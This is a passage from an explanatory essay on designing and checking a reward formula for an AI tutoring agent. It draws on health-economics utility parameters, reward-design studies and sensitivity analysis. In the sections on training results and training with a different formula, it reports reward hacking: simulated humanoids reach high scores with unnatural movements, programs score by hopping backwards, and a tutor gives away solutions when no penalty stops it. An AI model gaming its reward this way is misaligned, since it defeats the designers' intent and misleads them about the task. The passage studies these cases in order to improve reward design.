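- Minimal consumption, m, is the level at which a year in full health is no better than being dead. Their global example uses 300 dollars a year, well below the World Bank's poverty line.
- Standard consumption, s, is the level at which a year in full health counts as 1. They use 30,000 dollars, roughly what a typical American lives on.
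- The elasticity, η, controls how quickly extra consumption loses value. They use 1.26, from surveys of life satisfaction.

With these values, raising someone's consumption from 600 to 30,000 dollars adds 0.76 to a year's score, and raising it from 30,000 to 100,000 adds 0.11. Cookson and colleagues prove that the ratio of these two gains doesn't depend on m or s, which set only the zero and unit of u(c). But m strongly affects how the formula values a longer life. A healthy person living on 5,000 dollars scores 0.74 a year when m is 300 dollars. If m is 10,000 dollars, which they also test, the same person scores −0.79, and each extra year lowers the lifetime total. Minimal consumption, like the tutor's neutral session, marks the point at which an extra period adds nothing to the total.

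They also give a version with an interaction parameter α, which is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product. Because evidence is mixed on whether money is worth more in good health, they use the sum and suggest testing α at 0.5 and −1. On their scale, the tutor's weights correspond to an α of 1/3. The published parameters may be wrong, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the results change.

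### Three ways to justify a formula

A designer can defend the tutor's formula by showing that it matches people's preferences, that it follows from axioms, or that agents learn well from it. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the others.

The weights, the square roots and the neutral session all come from the teachers' preferences. To test whether the formula matches those preferences, the designer needs judgements that were not used to fit it. Chang and colleagues compared their reward model with experienced teachers on 300 pairs of conversations. The model's rankings matched the teachers' on 82% of the pairs overall, 94% of the clear cases and 69% of the close ones. This is good evidence that the scores put conversations in roughly the right order, but little evidence that the gaps between scores are right. A sum over many sessions also depends on those gaps,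 so a designer should add comparisons between histories or gambles.

The axioms of expected utility and the condition of mutual utility independence determine the formula's form, but they don't imply that the weights should be 0.4. Practical requirements can also narrow the choice, but they don't show what people want. Zamora and colleagues find that an insurer's limit on the cost of a QALY changes predictably with income and severity only if health and consumption are complements or independent. The insurer therefore has a reason to hope K isn't negative, but patients' preferences may still make it negative.

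Training results show whether an agent can increase its score, but the score may be a poor one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, then repeatedly trains an agent on it and revises it. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. On tasks where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs scored about as well by hopping backwards and rocking on the spot.

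A formula adjusted repeatedly until training succeeds may also suit one algorithm and one length of training but fail with others. Knox and colleagues asked researchers on self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that replied had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept changing the reward after watching an agent only if the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task is.

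### Training with a different formula

The formula that best describes the teachers' preferences may still be a poor training signal. The square root is very steep near zero. With learning at 0, raising wellbeing from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.04, as much as raising it from 0.81 to 1, so a tiny error in the score of a very bad session could have a large effect. A designer might replace the lowest part of the curve with a straight line during training. Other parts of the formula may not affect training at all. If GRPO compares several attempts at the same session, subtracting 0.45 from all of them changes nothing, so the neutral value matters only for training the agent to decide whether to hold another session.

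Training may also need conditions that the teachers never mentioned. Macina and colleagues replace the whole reward with a fixed penalty if the tutor says something false or hands over the solution. When they trained their smallest model without this penalty, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%. The simulated student's measured gain hardly changed, at 0.23 against 0.25, so the learning score alone gave the tutor almost no incentive to withhold the solution.

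An earlier tutoring project, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), rewarded the student's success and subtracted a penalty λ if any judge rejected the tutor's teaching. The researchers expected that the tutor would give away many answers with λ at 0, and that with a very large λ only the teaching would matter and students might solve fewer problems. They also tried a version in which a rejected conversation scored −λ whatever the student achieved. A designer can adjust λ to get good behaviour, but λ doesn't measure how much anyone values good teaching.

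Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and any training rewards separately, and reporting the total for each. Of the ten self-driving papers they studied closely, eight added guidance to the reward, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, without explaining which parts of the reward were guidance.

Some additions leave the best policy unchanged, such as potential-based bonuses that are zero in every final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that a designer may want to relax this requirement to speed up learning. That is a reasonable risk if the designer judges the trained agent by the original formula. The designer can also make the addition temporary. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty for crashes, so that a car learns to drive at all, and gradually raising it to its true value.

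The conditions of training also affect how much to trust the formula. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and has the agent act cautiously in new ones. If the teachers on the panel were thinking of confident adults, their answers are weaker evidence of what they would want for anxious ten-year-olds.

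### Checks

The designer should vary each number and see which conclusions change. In the table of histories, Steady comes first under the elicited formula only if the two weights, kept equal, are between 0.38 and 0.44. At 0.35 the formula gives the same ranking as the product, and at 0.45 it gives the same ranking as the sum. With the square roots, Steady comes first at any common weight up to 0.76, so the teachers' answer about uneven histories matters more here than the exact weights.

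The ranking of sessions is more sensitive to where the zeros are set. With the square roots, a session at (0.81, 0.25) scores 0.65 and one at (0.36, 0.49) scores 0.60. If the designer moves the zero of wellbeing up to 0.2 without asking for new weights and curves, the scores become 0.51 and 0.55, and the order reverses. The agent's decision to continue is just as sensitive to the choice of neutral session. A session at (0.25, 0.16) is worth 0.40, so the agent stops if the neutral session is worth 0.45, but would carry on if the teachers had chosen (0.16, 0.16) as neutral, which is worth 0.35.

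Knox and colleagues suggest checking a formula's ranking of a few extreme cases against common sense. Under seven of the nine driving rewards they examined, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scored higher than leaving the car parked. They also calculated, for each reward, the crash rate above which staying parked would score higher. For all nine, one of which was for a racing game, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. For the tutor, a guaranteed session at (0.64, 0.64) has a utility of 0.77, so the agent would give it up for a chance of a perfect session if the risk of a worthless one were below 23%. If teachers find that reckless, the formula is faulty.

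Each attribute also needs to be reported separately, because the overall score can rise while the score for one attribute falls. When Chang and colleagues added the penalty for length, their average score rose from 92.1 to 92.9, but the score for guiding students with questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6. Attributes left out of the reward need to be reported too. Macina and colleagues didn't reward encouragement, and affirmations made up only 2.0% of the trained tutor's moves, about the same as before training.

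The final judgements should come from people or models that had no part in training. Macina and colleagues used one AI judge for training and another for testing, and one of their tests also used a different simulated student. Editing a few recorded sessions, for example by removing all the encouragement, shows whether the scores change as they should.

People's judgements also need checking, because Muslimani and colleagues warn that their measure of agreement can mislead if stated preferences don't reflect what people believe. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between two raters was 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task but only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. Teachers will probably find it easier to agree on how much a student has learned than on how the student felt, so the designer should collect more judgements of wellbeing and ask the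 students themselves.
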